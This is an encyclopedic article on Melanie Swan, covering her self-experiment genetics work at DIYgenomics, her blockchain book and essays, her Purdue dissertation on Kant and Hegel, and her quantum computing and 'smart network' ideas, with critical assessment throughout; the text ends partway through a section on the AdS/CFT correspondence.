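# Melanie Swan: her career, her work and her views on artificial intelligence

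## From finance and telecoms to DIYgenomics

Melanie Swan is an American entrepreneur, author and philosopher who has worked on personal genetics, blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central record-keeper), quantum computing and artificial intelligence. After a first career in finance and telecoms, in 2010 she founded DIYgenomics, a non-profit that helped people read their own genetic data and run small health studies on themselves. She later founded the Institute for Blockchain Studies, and in 2015 published the book *Blockchain: Blueprint for a New Economy*. She holds a master's degree in philosophy from Kingston University London and Université Paris 8 and a doctorate from Purdue University, and has been a research associate at University College London's Centre for Blockchain Technologies. In 2023 she returned to genetics with a genome analysis under the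 DIYgenomics name.

### Business career

The record of her early career comes mostly from short author biographies, which authors usually supply themselves. According to Edge, an online magazine that has published her essays, she earned a BA in French and economics at Georgetown University and an MBA in finance at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. She then held management and finance jobs at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in Los Angeles, the fund manager Fidelity in Boston, the bank J.P. Morgan in New York and the internet-access company iPass in Silicon Valley, and was director of research at Ovum RHK, a telecoms consultancy. Edge gives no dates for these jobs, but *Genetic Science Oozes Out of Amateurs' Garages*, a 2010 Live Science news report, says she had been an entrepreneur in Silicon Valley for 12 years, which would put her arrival there at about 1998.

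She also started companies. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Melanie Swan, MBA*, describes her as a hedge fund manager and the founder of GroupPurchase, which organized small businesses into buying groups. Her 2012 research papers give the address of another of her firms, the MS Futures Group in Palo Alto. Neither of her degrees was in biology, so she came to genetics as an outsider, and she held as a principle that people without formal training could do useful research on their own health.

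### What a genetic test offered in 2010

A customer of 23andMe, Navigenics or deCODE sent off a tube of saliva and got back a list of disease risks. The companies checked several hundred thousand single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions where people commonly differ by one DNA letter, rather than reading the whole genome. They then compared the customer's letters with published studies that had associated particular SNPs with diseases. The kits went on sale around 2007, and in *Health 2050*, Swan (2012) estimated that the companies had 150,000 to 200,000 subscribers in total. David Kaufman of Johns Hopkins University reported that in an early 2010 survey of 1,046 customers, 94% gave curiosity as a reason for buying and 91% wanted to learn about future diseases, according to PLOS's *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* (2012).

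The answers they got were unreliable. For *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (2010), investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, bought ten tests from each of four companies at $299 to $999 apiece. They sent every company two DNA samples from each of five donors, one with the donor's true details and one with a false age or ethnicity, and compared the predictions for 15 diseases. American Medical News (2010) reported that one company put a 37-year-old woman's risk of leukaemia above average, another below average and a third at average. A 48-year-old man got the same three answers for prostate cancer. The GAO did not present this as a scientific study, and it used only five donors, but that is enough to show that four companies can disagree about the same DNA.

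Part of the trouble was that each company chose its own SNPs to score. DIYgenomics let users compare those choices through an open-source website and apps for Android and iPhone, which listed the genes each company examined, the normal variant and the mutations. In *diygenomics*, a talk from June 2010, Swan (2010) described a second tool that covered the genetics of response to some 250 drugs and marked a user's mutations in red. She said the app had been downloaded more than 1,100 times by then. By November 2011 she was using her own genome as the demonstration. In a recorded talk, Quantified Self's *Melanie Swan on Genomic Self-Hacking* (2011), she goes through some of her SNPs related to cancer, immunity and ageing. She also released the data for others to compare with their own.

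This kind of comparison can show a user why two companies disagree, but not which one is right, and often both had little evidence. Swan wrote in *Health 2050* that single SNPs may account for only up to 5% of the causes of disease.

SciCrunch's *DIYgenomics*, an entry in a registry of research resources, gives 2010 as the founding year. Its wording closely matches Swan's own description of the organisation, so it is probably not independent evidence. However, the date is consistent with Swan's June 2010 talk, in which she said that a first study was in progress and 25 more were in outline.

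### The vitamin B study

That first study is DIYgenomics' best documented project. It began with Raymond McCauley, a bioinformatics specialist at the DNA technology company Illumina, whose 23andMe results put his lifetime risk of macular degeneration, an eye disease, at 30%. He became curious about vitamin B, which may help preserve vision, and about a gene called MTHFR. The gene's enzyme helps turn folic acid (vitamin B9) into the form the body uses. When the enzyme works poorly, the amino acid homocysteine can build up in the blood, and doctors associate high homocysteine with heart disease and stroke. Swan had an MTHFR mutation too. The question was whether two SNPs in the gene could predict which vitamin supplement would work for a person.

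Dolgin (2010), in *Personalized investigation*, a news feature for *Nature Medicine*, followed the experiment from outside. Five people took part, Swan and McCauley among them, and all paid their own way. They went through a series of two-week phases:

1. no supplements;
2. Centrum, an ordinary multivitamin;
3. L-methylfolate, the more active form of the vitamin;
4. both together;
5. no supplements again.

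Between phases they had their blood tested for homocysteine. In four of the five, either supplement lowered it by almost a third. McCauley, the only one with two copies of the variant at both SNPs, had higher homocysteine on the multivitamin, and only L-methylfolate seemed to help. He changed his vitamins accordingly.

Swan's own account, in her 2012 review *Crowdsourced Health Research Studies* for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, is a little different. She wrote that the pilot ran from June to December 2010 and had seven participants, four of whom started with more homocysteine than recommended. The ordinary B vitamin worked best for five people and the active form for two. Dolgin's article appeared in September, so the most likely explanation is that two people joined after he wrote it. Swan and four co-authors had published the pilot in the *Journal of Participatory Medicine*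 in 2010.

Vitamin B was already known to lower homocysteine, and Swan told Live Science that the drop of about 30% was comparable to what large clinical trials had found. The new claim was about matching the vitamin to the gene, and the evidence for that came from one man, or at most two. According to Dolgin, everyone took the supplements in the same order with no break between them, so the effect of one could carry over into the next. Nobody took a placebo. Homocysteine also varies for other reasons, and people who start with a high reading tend to get a lower one next time regardless of what they take. Because homocysteine is only a marker, the study couldn't show whether the vitamins helped anyone's heart or eyes. Chris Hogg, a participant who worked at the biotech company Gilead Sciences, called it a proof of concept, which seems about right, since five people with day jobs had asked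 a question, tried something and measured the outcome.

Swan knew the numbers were too small. She told Dolgin that reaching statistical significance would take an automated platform where anyone could post a study and share a genome. She turned to Genomera, a start-up whose advisory board she sat on, to provide one. The vitamin study became Genomera's first open project. Participants needed a 23andMe-type test and would spend around $500 in all, by her estimate. By January 2012 the study had 24 participants. DIYgenomics had six other studies open at the time, on subjects such as ageing and mental performance, including one on memory with the University of Geneva.

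### The case for crowdsourced studies

Swan's 2012 review is her fullest defence of this way of working. She uses "crowdsourced health study" to mean one that recruits through open calls, mostly online, whether professional researchers or the participants themselves run it. She searched the literature from 2000 to 2011, and because much of the participant-run work never appeared in a journal, she also attended conferences and more than twenty Quantified Self meetups.

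The Quantified Self is a movement of people who track their own sleep, diet, mood or symptoms and share what they find. Swan dates its first meeting to 10 September 2008 in San Francisco, with 28 people. Wolf and de Groot (2020), in *A Conceptual Framework for Personal Science*, place it in October 2008 in nearby Pacifica. Gary Wolf co-founded the company behind the movement, so his version is perhaps safer. Speakers at its meetings answer three questions: what they did, how they did it and what they learned. By 2019 the network had about 110 meeting groups in 30 countries.

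Swan argues that such studies complement clinical trials by coming before them. Her best example is lithium. A patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, came across a small Italian trial in which lithium had slowed the disease, with 16 people on the drug and 28 controls. The patient persuaded others to try it through PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share their records, and 348 began taking lithium under their doctors' supervision. Researchers at the company then compared 149 who had stayed on it for at least two months with 447 similar patients who had not taken it. They found no benefit, and later randomised trials also found none.

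Patients reached a correct answer early, even though it was not the one they wanted, but the example supports the participant-run model less than it first appears to. Vayena and Tasioulas (2013) point out in *Adapting Standards* that the company's researchers supplied the method for matching controls, did the analysis and wrote the paper. The other strong results in the review also depended on company researchers. 23andMe's study of Parkinson's disease, with 3,426 cases and 29,624 controls, confirmed 20 known genetic associations and found two new ones, but the firm's scientists ran it and the customers filled in questionnaires. The projects that participants organised themselves were much smaller. In the Butter Mind experiment, 45 people tested whether eating two ounces of butter a day improved their arithmetic. A blog post reported that it did, but the experiment did not control for IQ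 or education.

Swan also lists Quantified Self, Genomera and DIYgenomics as the largest participant-run communities. The ranking is hers alone, and she had founded DIYgenomics and advised one of the other two. By her own figures, Quantified Self had 5,524 members in January 2012, Genomera had a little over 300 volunteers, and the main DIYgenomics study had 24 participants.

In *Health 2050*, published six months later, she fits these studies into a larger plan for preventive medicine. She says that 80% of a condition's life cycle passes before it shows clinically, and that people should act during that time. Self-tracking devices would be a person's first line of defence, health advisers and fellow patients the second, and doctors and hospitals the third. She calls crowdsourced studies the "venture capital round" of research, meaning that many low-cost studies would be run and institutions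 would take up the promising ones. She does not address a weakness in this comparison. Investors find out fairly soon which bets have failed, but a study with seven people and no control group can appear to show an effect where there is none.

### Objections and replies

To her credit, Swan gives a good part of the review to objections. She concedes that self-selected volunteers are often like-minded and may not represent the people a study is about. The vitamin pilot, whose volunteers included bioinformatics specialists and a biotech strategist, is a fair example. She proposes checking genetic results against larger association studies, which would help. She also suggests recruiting through patient advocacy groups, which would bring in more people, but they would still be self-selected because they chose to join a group.

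Swan regards small samples as a problem of funding and tools that better platforms would ease. She responds to criticism about missing controls by saying that looser designs keep costs low and make studies feasible at all. She also mentions crossover studies, where each person tries every treatment and serves as their own comparison. This is a sound reply for something that responds within weeks, like homocysteine, provided that the order of treatments is random, but it would not work for a disease that takes decades to appear.

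Swan is least convincing on self-reported data. She argues that participants have nothing to gain from falsifying their results and that organisers can ask for laboratory reports, as DIYgenomics did. That is true, but honest people also misremember, and they see improvement where they hope for it. She cites a finding that crowdsourced data were at least as good as data from traditional samples, but it comes from a paper by Behrend and colleagues about survey research, not patients.

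Research institutions send studies on people to an ethics review board before the studies begin. Swan thought this a poor fit for self-experiments that change as they go, and proposed dividing up the board's work. Outside experts would examine the protocol, one approval could apply to a whole area of research, and group insurance would cover liability. Two independent experts advised on the vitamin pilot.

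Vayena and Tasioulas, an ethicist and a legal philosopher, took up the same problem a year later and were more cautious. They argued that self-experimenters can harm mainly themselves, which weakens the case for regulating them, but that they may also take foolish risks in the hope of benefiting and may press others to follow. They proposed sorting projects by who runs them and how dangerous they are. Institutions that are recognised by the state or seek a profit should go through ordinary review. Informal groups should have a lighter review if the risk is more than minimal, and otherwise none. The vitamin study is hard to classify under this scheme. Shop-bought vitamins and a few blood tests look like minimal risk, but Vayena and Tasioulas count loss of privacy as a risk, and the participants appeared under their own names, with their study data online. DIYgenomics was also a non-profit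 organisation, and might have counted as an institution.

### What became of the model

Some researchers now call this kind of self-study personal science, though the term is still uncommon. Wolf and de Groot define it as the use of empirical methods to explore personal questions, and they distinguish it from citizen science, which aims at knowledge that holds for people in general. Swan had wanted both to find a better vitamin for McCauley and to learn something general about MTHFR.

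The personal half has lasted better. *Epistemic agency in self-tracking* (Riggare, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 published studies that drew on self-tracking. In 19 of them, the trackers had a real part in every stage, from the question to the conclusions, and often co-authored the paper. In 17, they only collected data for researchers. The reviewers, who disclose that they belong to the Quantified Self community, assessed who controlled the work, not whether the findings were correct.

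Pooling results has gone less well. Kloppenborg, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing a wiki-based community knowledge management system for personal science*, observed that people still tend to build their methods from scratch for each new project, and that no shared body of knowledge had accumulated despite years of forums, blogs and meetings. They built a wiki to start one. Swan had expected small studies to add up and feed into trials, but twelve years after her review they had barely begun to add up.

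It is unclear whether DIYgenomics is still active. Its entry on SciStarter, a directory of citizen science projects, invites volunteers to join the "first study", which was the vitamin study, so nobody seems to have updated the entry for a long time. Swan still used the DIYgenomics name in her 2023 genome analysis, but that does not show that anyone was still enrolling in studies.

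## Blockchain, the New School and public essays

A few years after founding DIYgenomics, Swan returned to university to study philosophy. A 2014 conference biography from Arizona State University's College of Law lists her affiliations as Kingston University London, Université Paris 8 and Singularity University, and her interests as cognitive enhancement, nanotechnology, synthetic biology, anti-ageing technologies and big data. Her listed interests did not include blockchain, although she had written a book on it within a year.

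### Two master's degrees

The Kingston and Paris 8 degree was an MA in contemporary continental philosophy, the mainly French and German tradition that descends from Kant and Hegel. Swan probably finished it in 2015 or early 2016. Coursalytics' *Melanie Swan*, which reproduces a Singularity University faculty biography, mentions only recent coursework in the programme. The author note for her 2015 book, on the bookseller Powell's site, calls her an MA candidate. Her biography for a March 2016 London School of Economics post lists the degree as complete.

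She was then a "Philosopher and Economic Theorist" at the New School for Social Research, a graduate school in New York, according to her Edge biography. Her biographies leave it unclear whether she took a degree there. Edge lists only the Kingston and Paris 8 MA. World Scientific, which published a later book of hers on quantum computing, lists only an MA in philosophy from the New School. *Melanie Swan*, an undated International Institute of Communications profile from her time at Purdue, lists both.

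She seems to hold both degrees and to have taken the New School one second, since the biographies that omit it date from when she was still there. However, none of these biographies is a university record.

### How a blockchain keeps its records

A bank keeps one ledger, and its customers trust it to do so honestly. Bitcoin, the digital currency that someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released in January 2009, replaces the bank with thousands of computers that hold copies of a shared ledger and follow a common rule for adding to it.

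Suppose Alice has 5 coins and owes Bob 2. Her wallet software writes a transaction that spends the 5 coins, pays 2 to Bob and 2.99 back to Alice, and leaves 0.01 as a fee. She signs it with her private key, a secret number, and sends it to the network. Each computer checks the signature, then checks its own copy of the ledger to make sure she hasn't already spent those coins. But if Alice has also signed a payment of the same 5 coins to Carol, each transaction looks valid by itself, and the computers have to agree on which one to accept.

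Computers called miners make the choice. A miner gathers waiting transactions into a block and searches by trial and error for a number that gives the block an acceptable hash, a short code that a standard algorithm computes from any data. Changing a single character of the data changes the whole code. Finding the right number takes enormous computing power, but anyone can check it almost instantly. The first miner to succeed collects Alice's fee and some new coins, and the others add the block to their copies and start on the next one. A new block is added about every ten minutes. If two miners succeed at nearly the same moment, the computers follow whichever chain goes on to contain more work.

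Each block also includes the hash of the block before it. To take back her payment to Bob, Alice would have to redo the work for the block containing it and every later one, and overtake all the other miners. Swan calls such a system "trustless" because Bob need not trust Alice or a bank, though he does have to trust that nobody controls most of the computing power. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, replaced mining in 2022 with a system in which the computers' owners put up coins as a deposit and can lose them for cheating.

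A smart contract is a program on the ledger that can hold money and pay it out under agreed conditions. Suppose a farmer pays an insurer 5 coins for drought insurance, and the insurer locks 100 coins in the contract. If a weather feed reports less than 20 mm of rain in June, the program sends the 100 coins to the farmer. Otherwise, it returns them to the insurer. The farmer doesn't have to file a claim, and the insurer can't refuse to pay. But the program also pays out if the feed reports too little rain because the gauge was broken. Swan (2016) made a similar point in her LSE post, *Blockchains may replace the institutions that safeguard commercial activities*. She wrote that code executes even when conditions have changed, while people can use discretion about an ordinary contract.

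### *Blockchain: Blueprint for a New Economy*

Swan argues in her O'Reilly book that money is only the first use of blockchain. In the preface, written in late 2014, she divides the uses into three groups. Blockchain 1.0 is currency, including payments and remittances. Blockchain 2.0 is contracts, covering the rest of finance and property: stocks, bonds, loans, mortgages, titles and smart contracts. Blockchain 3.0 is everything beyond markets, such as government, health, science, literacy and art.

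The step from the first group to the others depends on what she calls smart property. If every house, car or patent had a unique identifier on the ledger, its owner could sell it the way Alice pays Bob. Swan thought this would give the Web the economic layer it lacked. She saw blockchain as a possible fifth computing paradigm, after the mainframe, the personal computer, the Internet, and social and mobile networking. She suggested that it could spread much faster than the Internet had because so many people were already online.

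She also argued for blockchain on political grounds. Governments had stopped card companies from processing donations to WikiLeaks, she wrote, and a decentralised currency would let such organisations receive donations anyway. She said regulation backed by institutional lobbying had "effectively crippled" consumer genome services, which DIYgenomics depended on. In November 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration had ordered 23andMe, one of those services, to stop marketing its health reports.

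One of her examples is registering intellectual property. The owner of a file, even a 9-gigabyte genome, computes its hash, a 64-character code, and records it on the blockchain with a timestamp. The file stays private. Anyone who later receives it can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file. The method works and costs little, but it proves only that the file existed by a certain date, so a thief could register someone else's song.

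Swan said that she was not predicting the industry's success and that Bitcoin might be defunct within a year. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Conclusion*, she expects centralised and decentralised systems to exist side by side, much as radio increased record sales instead of ending them. These cautions fit awkwardly with the preface's suggestion that blockchain might reorganise all human activity, and they make the book hard to prove wrong. In *Ronald Bailey Extols the Revolutionary Implications of Blockchain Technology*, a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Bailey accepted the larger claim without question and was persuaded that the platform was as significant as the creation of the Internet.

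Swan made a more definite forecast in her LSE post. Banks were then testing private ledgers, which only approved users can join. She compared these to AOL and CompuServe, the closed online services of the early Internet, and thought users could move over time to public ledgers open to anyone. She named scalability, the capacity to handle many more transactions, as a major unsolved problem.

### The institute, the symposium and blocktime

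Swan founded the Institute for Blockchain Studies in 2014, according to an undated introduction to one of her essays on the trade site the-blockchain.com. Her biographies name her as its founder and list it among her start-ups, but they mention no staff, members, funding or research programme. It may have been little more than a name for her own writing and speaking. The International Institute of Communications calls it the "Institute for Blockchain Technology", probably by mistake.

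In 2017 Swan and Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar who studies blockchain governance, introduced a symposium called "Toward a Philosophy of Blockchain" in the journal *Metaphilosophy*. They asked what a philosophy of a particular technology should consist of, and grouped the questions around meaning, mathematical models of reality, and the institutions that organise social life. The questions about institutions matter most for Swan's forecast, since money, property and contract all depend on people accepting certain records as authoritative.

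Blocktime is Swan's term for time as measured by a blockchain. The sequence of blocks puts events in order, so computers on the network do not need to agree on the exact time. At one block every ten minutes, a day is about 144 blocks, and a programmer can set a contract to release money after 144 blocks instead of at noon tomorrow. In the 2016 Edge essay *Rethinking Authority With The Blockchain Crypto Enlightenment*, Swan wrote that this lets people assign time, which was previously fixed.

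This is true of the contract's internal schedule, but blocktime remains tied to the ordinary clock. Bitcoin's software adjusts mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, to keep blocks close to ten minutes apart. A borrower who is paid monthly would gain little from a mortgage that counted time in blocks.

### Abundance and the automated economy

In *Crypto Enlightenment and the Social Theory of Blockchains*, Swan (2015) described a shift from centralised to decentralised models as the possible start of a new Enlightenment. As part of her case, she argued that nearly all economic theories start from scarcity, but another copy of a program or a digital image costs almost nothing to make. Economists therefore needed a theory that also applied where scarcity was not the main factor.

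She expected much of the resulting economy to be automated. Smart contracts could take over whole industries, such as mortgage servicing, and machines could pay one another. The book's preface describes a car that pays slower cars a tiny sum to let it pass, and delivery drones that bid for priority.

Bitcoin is an awkward example of abundance, though, because its inventor created a digital object that people cannot copy, and the software limits the total to 21 million coins. Swan's machine economy also needs scarcity, since a car would have no reason to pay for passage on an empty road. Her point about free copies is sound for software in general, but blockchains make digital things scarce so that people can own and trade them.

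### Schuster's objection and the record since

A coin exists only as an entry in the ledger, so the ledger can hardly be wrong about who has it, but it can be wrong about who owns a house. Schuster (2021) argued in *Cloud Crypto Land*, a *Modern Law Review* article, that the law makes blockchain unsuitable for traditional assets unless its designers give up the features that made it worth using.

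Suppose Alice's house is registered on a blockchain and she dies without passing on her private key. By law the house goes to her daughter, but the ledger still lists Alice as the owner. Divorce, bankruptcy and fraud cause the same problem, because each can change who owns something without the old owner's signature. If nobody can correct the ledger, buyers can't rely on it, so it is useless as a register. If a court or registrar can correct it, everyone has to trust the registrar again, and the blockchain is pointless because the registrar could keep an ordinary database with much less effort. Smart contracts, which *Cloud crypto land* also covers, have a similar problem, since a judge may find that a payment the code has already made was unlawful.

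Lawmakers could respond by declaring the ledger authoritative, but few would want a thief with a stolen key to become the legal owner of a house. Germany's 2021 law on electronic securities lets companies issue bonds on a blockchain and requires a registrar to take responsibility for the register. A better reply to the charge of pointlessness is that several firms that now reconcile separate databases might still save time with one shared ledger, even if a registrar could overrule it. That would usefully improve record-keeping, but it would fall well short of the new social order Swan had in mind. Anderson Schillig (2023), in *'Lex cryptographi(c)a,' 'cloud crypto land' or what?*, cautioned both camps by arguing that legal writing on blockchain itself goes through a hype cycle.

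Events up to the end of 2025 mostly favour Schuster. In November 2022 the Australian Securities Exchange abandoned a blockchain replacement for its settlement system, at a cost of about A$250 million. That month the shipping company Maersk and IBM said they would shut down TradeLens, their blockchain for tracking cargo. Both were private ledgers, so Swan was right to doubt that model. Some financial business has moved to public ledgers. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, launched a fund on Ethereum in 2024 that invests in US government debt, but a conventional transfer agent manages its shares and only approved investors can hold them. In December 2025 American regulators cleared the Depository Trust Company, which already keeps the central records for most US securities, to offer blockchain versions of some holdings, with a start planned for 2026.

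Currency has done best of her three groups. By late 2025 there were about $300 billion of stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually dollars. Their two main issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze a holder's tokens, a central power that Bitcoin's design avoids. Bitcoin has become mainly an investment. El Salvador made it legal tender in 2021 but in January 2025 dropped the requirement that businesses accept it. The wider uses in health, science and government have produced many trials but few working replacements for existing registers.

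### Public roles and essays

During these years, well before she had a doctorate, Swan also gained a following among people interested in the long-term future of technology through work outside regular academic posts. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, called her an Affiliate Scholar when it posted the slides for *Crypto Enlightenment* (Swan, 2015). She was on the faculty of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that teaches executives and entrepreneurs about new technologies but does not grant ordinary degrees. Her Edge biography also credits her with designing group simulations, including one called "The Trader's Pit".

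Edge, which put one question a year to a large group of scientists and writers, asked in 2014 which scientific idea was ready for retirement. In *The Scientific Method*, Swan (2014) chose the belief that there is only one scientific method. She argued that testing a hypothesis made sense when data were scarce, but that researchers can now search huge datasets for patterns, recruit volunteers online and build new organisms instead of observing existing ones. She wanted these approaches to supplement the traditional method, a milder position than her opening call to retire it. The traditional method is still necessary in her own field, where PatientsLikeMe's lithium data would have meant little without matched controls.

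In her 2016 answer, the essay on blockchain and authority, Swan took Kant's idea of enlightenment, that people should think for themselves instead of deferring to others, and applied it to institutions. She wrote that people had so far organised large-scale activity only through hierarchies, and that blockchains allowed them to try other forms of economy and government. She regarded the technology as neutral and said that its users would decide whether it was good news. Her claim about hierarchies is too strong, since markets and Internet standards coordinate very large numbers of people without a single hierarchy.

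A year later, in *Included Middle*, Swan proposed that a logical idea of the philosopher Stéphane Lupasco should be better known. Classical logic has a law of excluded middle, under which either a statement or its negation is true. Lupasco added a third position, T, which contains both at a higher "level of reality". Swan's example was Schrödinger's cat, which in the thought experiment is neither definitely alive nor definitely dead until someone looks. She recommended the idea as a habit of mind for problems that seem to have only two answers.

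This is reasonable practical advice, but the logic is shaky. She conflates the excluded middle with the law of non-contradiction, a separate rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Quantum mechanics does not clearly violate either law. A superposition is a single definite state in the theory's mathematics. The best-known quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed in 1936, keeps versions of both laws and gives up the distributive law for combining "and" with "or".

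## The Purdue doctorate, UCL and quantum computing

Swan returned to the idea of a third position in *Kant and Hegel's Philosophical Thirds*, her PhD dissertation at Purdue University in Indiana. Purdue's repository lists the dissertation, so sources that credit the doctorate to Kingston, where she took a master's degree, are wrong.

Purdue's entry has no year for her doctorate. On 4 February 2021, a profile on Live Forever Club, a website about longevity, still placed her in Purdue's philosophy department and listed her MBA and both philosophy MAs but no doctorate. The author note for *Quantum Computing for the Brain* (Swan, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) includes the PhD. She therefore probably finished in 2021 or 2022, though author notes go out of date and she may have finished slightly earlier.

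### Joining sensation to concept

The dissertation is about how the senses and concepts work together, a problem that Kant raised in a 1772 letter to his former student Marcus Herz. When someone perceives a kettle, the senses deliver particular things, such as a patch of grey or a hissing noise, but the concept of a kettle is general and has no colour or sound. Swan argues that most scholars have concentrated on the senses and concepts themselves and neglected the structure of the connection between them. In her view a third element has to connect them, which is imagination for Kant and what she calls self-conscious explanation for Hegel.

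Suppose a woman in her kitchen hears a hiss, then sees a lid rattle and steam come out, and thinks that the water is boiling. On Kant's account, her senses give her the hiss, the rattle and the steam one after another. To connect them she needs imagination, which for Kant is the ability to hold on to what is no longer present and combine it with what is. Her understanding supplies the concepts. Some are ordinary, like "kettle", and some are what Kant called categories, such as cause, which he thought any experience of objects requires. To judge that the heat made the water boil, she has to take the order of events as fixed, with the heat before the steam. The category of cause applies to her sensations through their order in time, which is why Swan puts time at the centre of the problem.

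Hegel's account starts when the woman asks why the kettle lid is rattling. She answers that steam pressure is pushing it, which places an invisible force behind a visible event. But if someone asks how she knows about the force, she points to the lid. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel argued that explanations like this split one event into an appearance and a force and then put them back together. When she notices that she made the split herself, she becomes aware of her own thinking in what she took to be a fact about the kettle. The moving lid and the concept of pressure are now two sides of one explanation. For Hegel this process also has a history. People explained suction by nature's horror of a vacuum before they had a concept of air pressure, so what the woman can understand depends partly on what others worked out before her.

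The kettle also shows a weakness in Hegel's argument. Pressure is more than another name for the rattling, because a gauge can measure it and the reading predicts the water's boiling point.

Swan takes a side in a current dispute about Kant, over whether perception already involves concepts. Non-conceptualists read Kant as allowing that a cat in the same kitchen, which has no categories, can still perceive things in space, such as the steam. Conceptualists, including Swan, say that for Kant nothing appears as an object until the categories have been applied. Her evidence is section 26 of the *Critique of Pure Reason* and a notoriously difficult footnote to it. Kant writes there that the unity of space and time comes before all concepts, which non-conceptualists can quote, but also that it depends on an act of combination that the senses do not perform, which conceptualists can quote.

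A difficulty for her position is that Kant says, in another note to the same section, that imagination and understanding are one activity under two names. If imagination is just the understanding at work on the senses, there are only two elements, and the more conceptualist the reading, the harder it is to find a third. Swan can reply that by a third element she means a position in the structure, which the understanding could occupy while doing a different job. That seems a fair answer for Kant, but Hegel is harder to fit because he denied that sensation and concept were ever separate in the way a connecting third element would require.

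Kant wrote in his chapter on schematism that a "third thing" must link categories to appearances. Swan adds a comparison with Hegel and claims that both men needed a third thing because both had to deal with time.

### The UCL affiliation

Swan's author notes from 2020 to 2022 also list her as a research associate at University College London's Centre for Blockchain Technologies. The centre used that title more loosely than is usual at British universities, where it normally means a salaried researcher. According to *UCL Center for Blockchain Technologies*, a page on the University of Zurich's site, the centre has more than 245 research and industry associates from UCL, other academic institutions and companies. Swan was a doctoral student in Indiana for part of this time, so she probably belonged to that network rather than holding a job in London.

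The centre opened in 2015 and drew on eight UCL departments. In The Next Web's *University College London tells us how it developed its blockchain program* (2018), the centre's staff called it a neutral think tank that avoided initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raise money by selling new digital tokens. They also said that a university programme run by Ripple, which sells blockchain payment services, funded its expansion. With that sponsor and a stated aim of fostering adoption, the centre was not neutral about whether people should use blockchains. There is no sign that the funding affected anything Swan wrote.

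It is unclear whether UCL still counts her as an associate. Paolo Tasca, who founded the centre, now directs the UK Centre for Blockchain Technologies, a joint venture of UCL, Oxford and Birmingham, according to GSpeakers' *Paolo Tasca*, a speaker bureau's biography that describes his time at UCL as past. The new centre held its launch in London on 26 February 2025, according to Only The Best Events' *UK CBT Launch Event*.

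### Blockchain economics and a cryonics survey

Tasca also co-edited *Blockchain Economics* (World Scientific, 2019) with Swan, Jason Potts of RMIT University in Melbourne, Soichiro Takagi of the University of Tokyo and Frank Witte, a physicist who teaches economics at UCL. The book is a collection of chapters by different people, although Swan's author notes describe her as a co-author. Potts and two colleagues had argued elsewhere that economists should treat a blockchain as a new kind of institution, comparable to a firm or a market, and not just as a cheaper way of keeping records. This was close to what Swan had been saying since 2015, and on the collection she worked with academic economists who took the idea seriously.

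In the same year she published a survey in the philosophy journal *Sophia* on attitudes to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Swan asked 316 people about the body, cryopreservation and revival, and related their answers to the question of how far a person's identity can change.

A sample of 316 is small for measuring opinion. Even if Swan had drawn it at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people who will fill in a questionnaire about freezing their bodies are probably more interested in the idea than most. Swan had conceded the same problem in her crowdsourced health studies. Answers about revival are also hypothetical, and someone who likes the idea may never sign a contract or pay for it.

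### Smart networks

*Quantum Computing: Physics, Blockchains, and Deep Learning Smart Networks* followed in 2020. nLab (2021), a research wiki for mathematics and physics, lists it as the second volume in the series "Between Science and Economics" and credits it to Swan, Witte and Renato P. dos Santos, a physicist at the Lutheran University of Brazil.

The book's main idea is the smart network, Swan's term for a network that computes and acts by itself as well as carrying messages. Email delivers a message and leaves the reader to decide what to do, whereas a blockchain with smart contracts moves money automatically when the contracts' conditions are met. Swan and her co-authors also count deep learning systems, fleets of self-driving cars, drones, automated advertising auctions and high-frequency trading as smart networks.

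Quantum computers matter to the argument in two ways, and the more practical one is the threat they pose to blockchains. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both. A quantum algorithm makes the combinations that lead to wrong answers cancel out. This helps only with certain problems, including recovering a private key from its public key. Peter Shor found a method for doing this in 1994, and someone with a large enough quantum computer could use it to forge Alice's signature and spend her coins. The book has chapters on cryptography that would resist such an attack. This part of the argument rests on settled mathematics, and in August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published signature schemes designed for the purpose.

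Swan and her co-authors also use quantum theory more speculatively, in a proposed "smart network field theory" that has a classical and a quantum version. A field theory describes a quantity that has a value at every point, such as the temperature in a room. It lets a physicist predict how heat spreads without following each molecule. Swan and her co-authors wanted a similar way to describe networks too large to follow part by part. They were especially interested in criticality, the condition in which a small disturbance can spread through the whole system. On 6 May 2010, for example, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour while trading programs reacted to one another. With a good field theory of markets, regulators could tell when such a crash was close.

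In 1982 John Hopfield used physics to explain a simple neural network, showing that it behaves like a spin glass, a disordered magnet. He defined an energy for the network and proved that each step lowers it or leaves it unchanged, so the network settles into a stable state, which can serve as a memory. Someone would have to find an equally useful equation for trading or traffic. It may not exist, because traders, unlike molecules, which obey the same fixed laws, change their behaviour when they learn what a model predicts.

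### The AdS/CFT correspondence

The authors used the AdS/CFT correspondence for the quantum version of their theory. This correspondence, which Juan Maldacena proposed in 1997, is a conjectured equivalence between a theory with gravity in a volume and a theory without gravity on the volume's boundary.

The volume is anti-de Sitter space (AdS), a curved model of space and time. Its simplest version looks like a solid cylinder. Each horizontal slice is the whole of space at one moment, and time runs upwards. The physics on the cylinder's surface is a conformal field theory (CFT), a highly symmetrical quantum theory of particles and fields. Maldacena proposed that the interior and the surface are the same physics in different terms, with a dictionary for translating between them. One particle in the interior might correspond to a collection of particles on the surface. If two particles inside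 have a 40% chance of colliding, the matching collections on the surface have a 40% chance too. Physicists call the relation holographic because a hologram also stores a three-dimensional scene on a flat surface.

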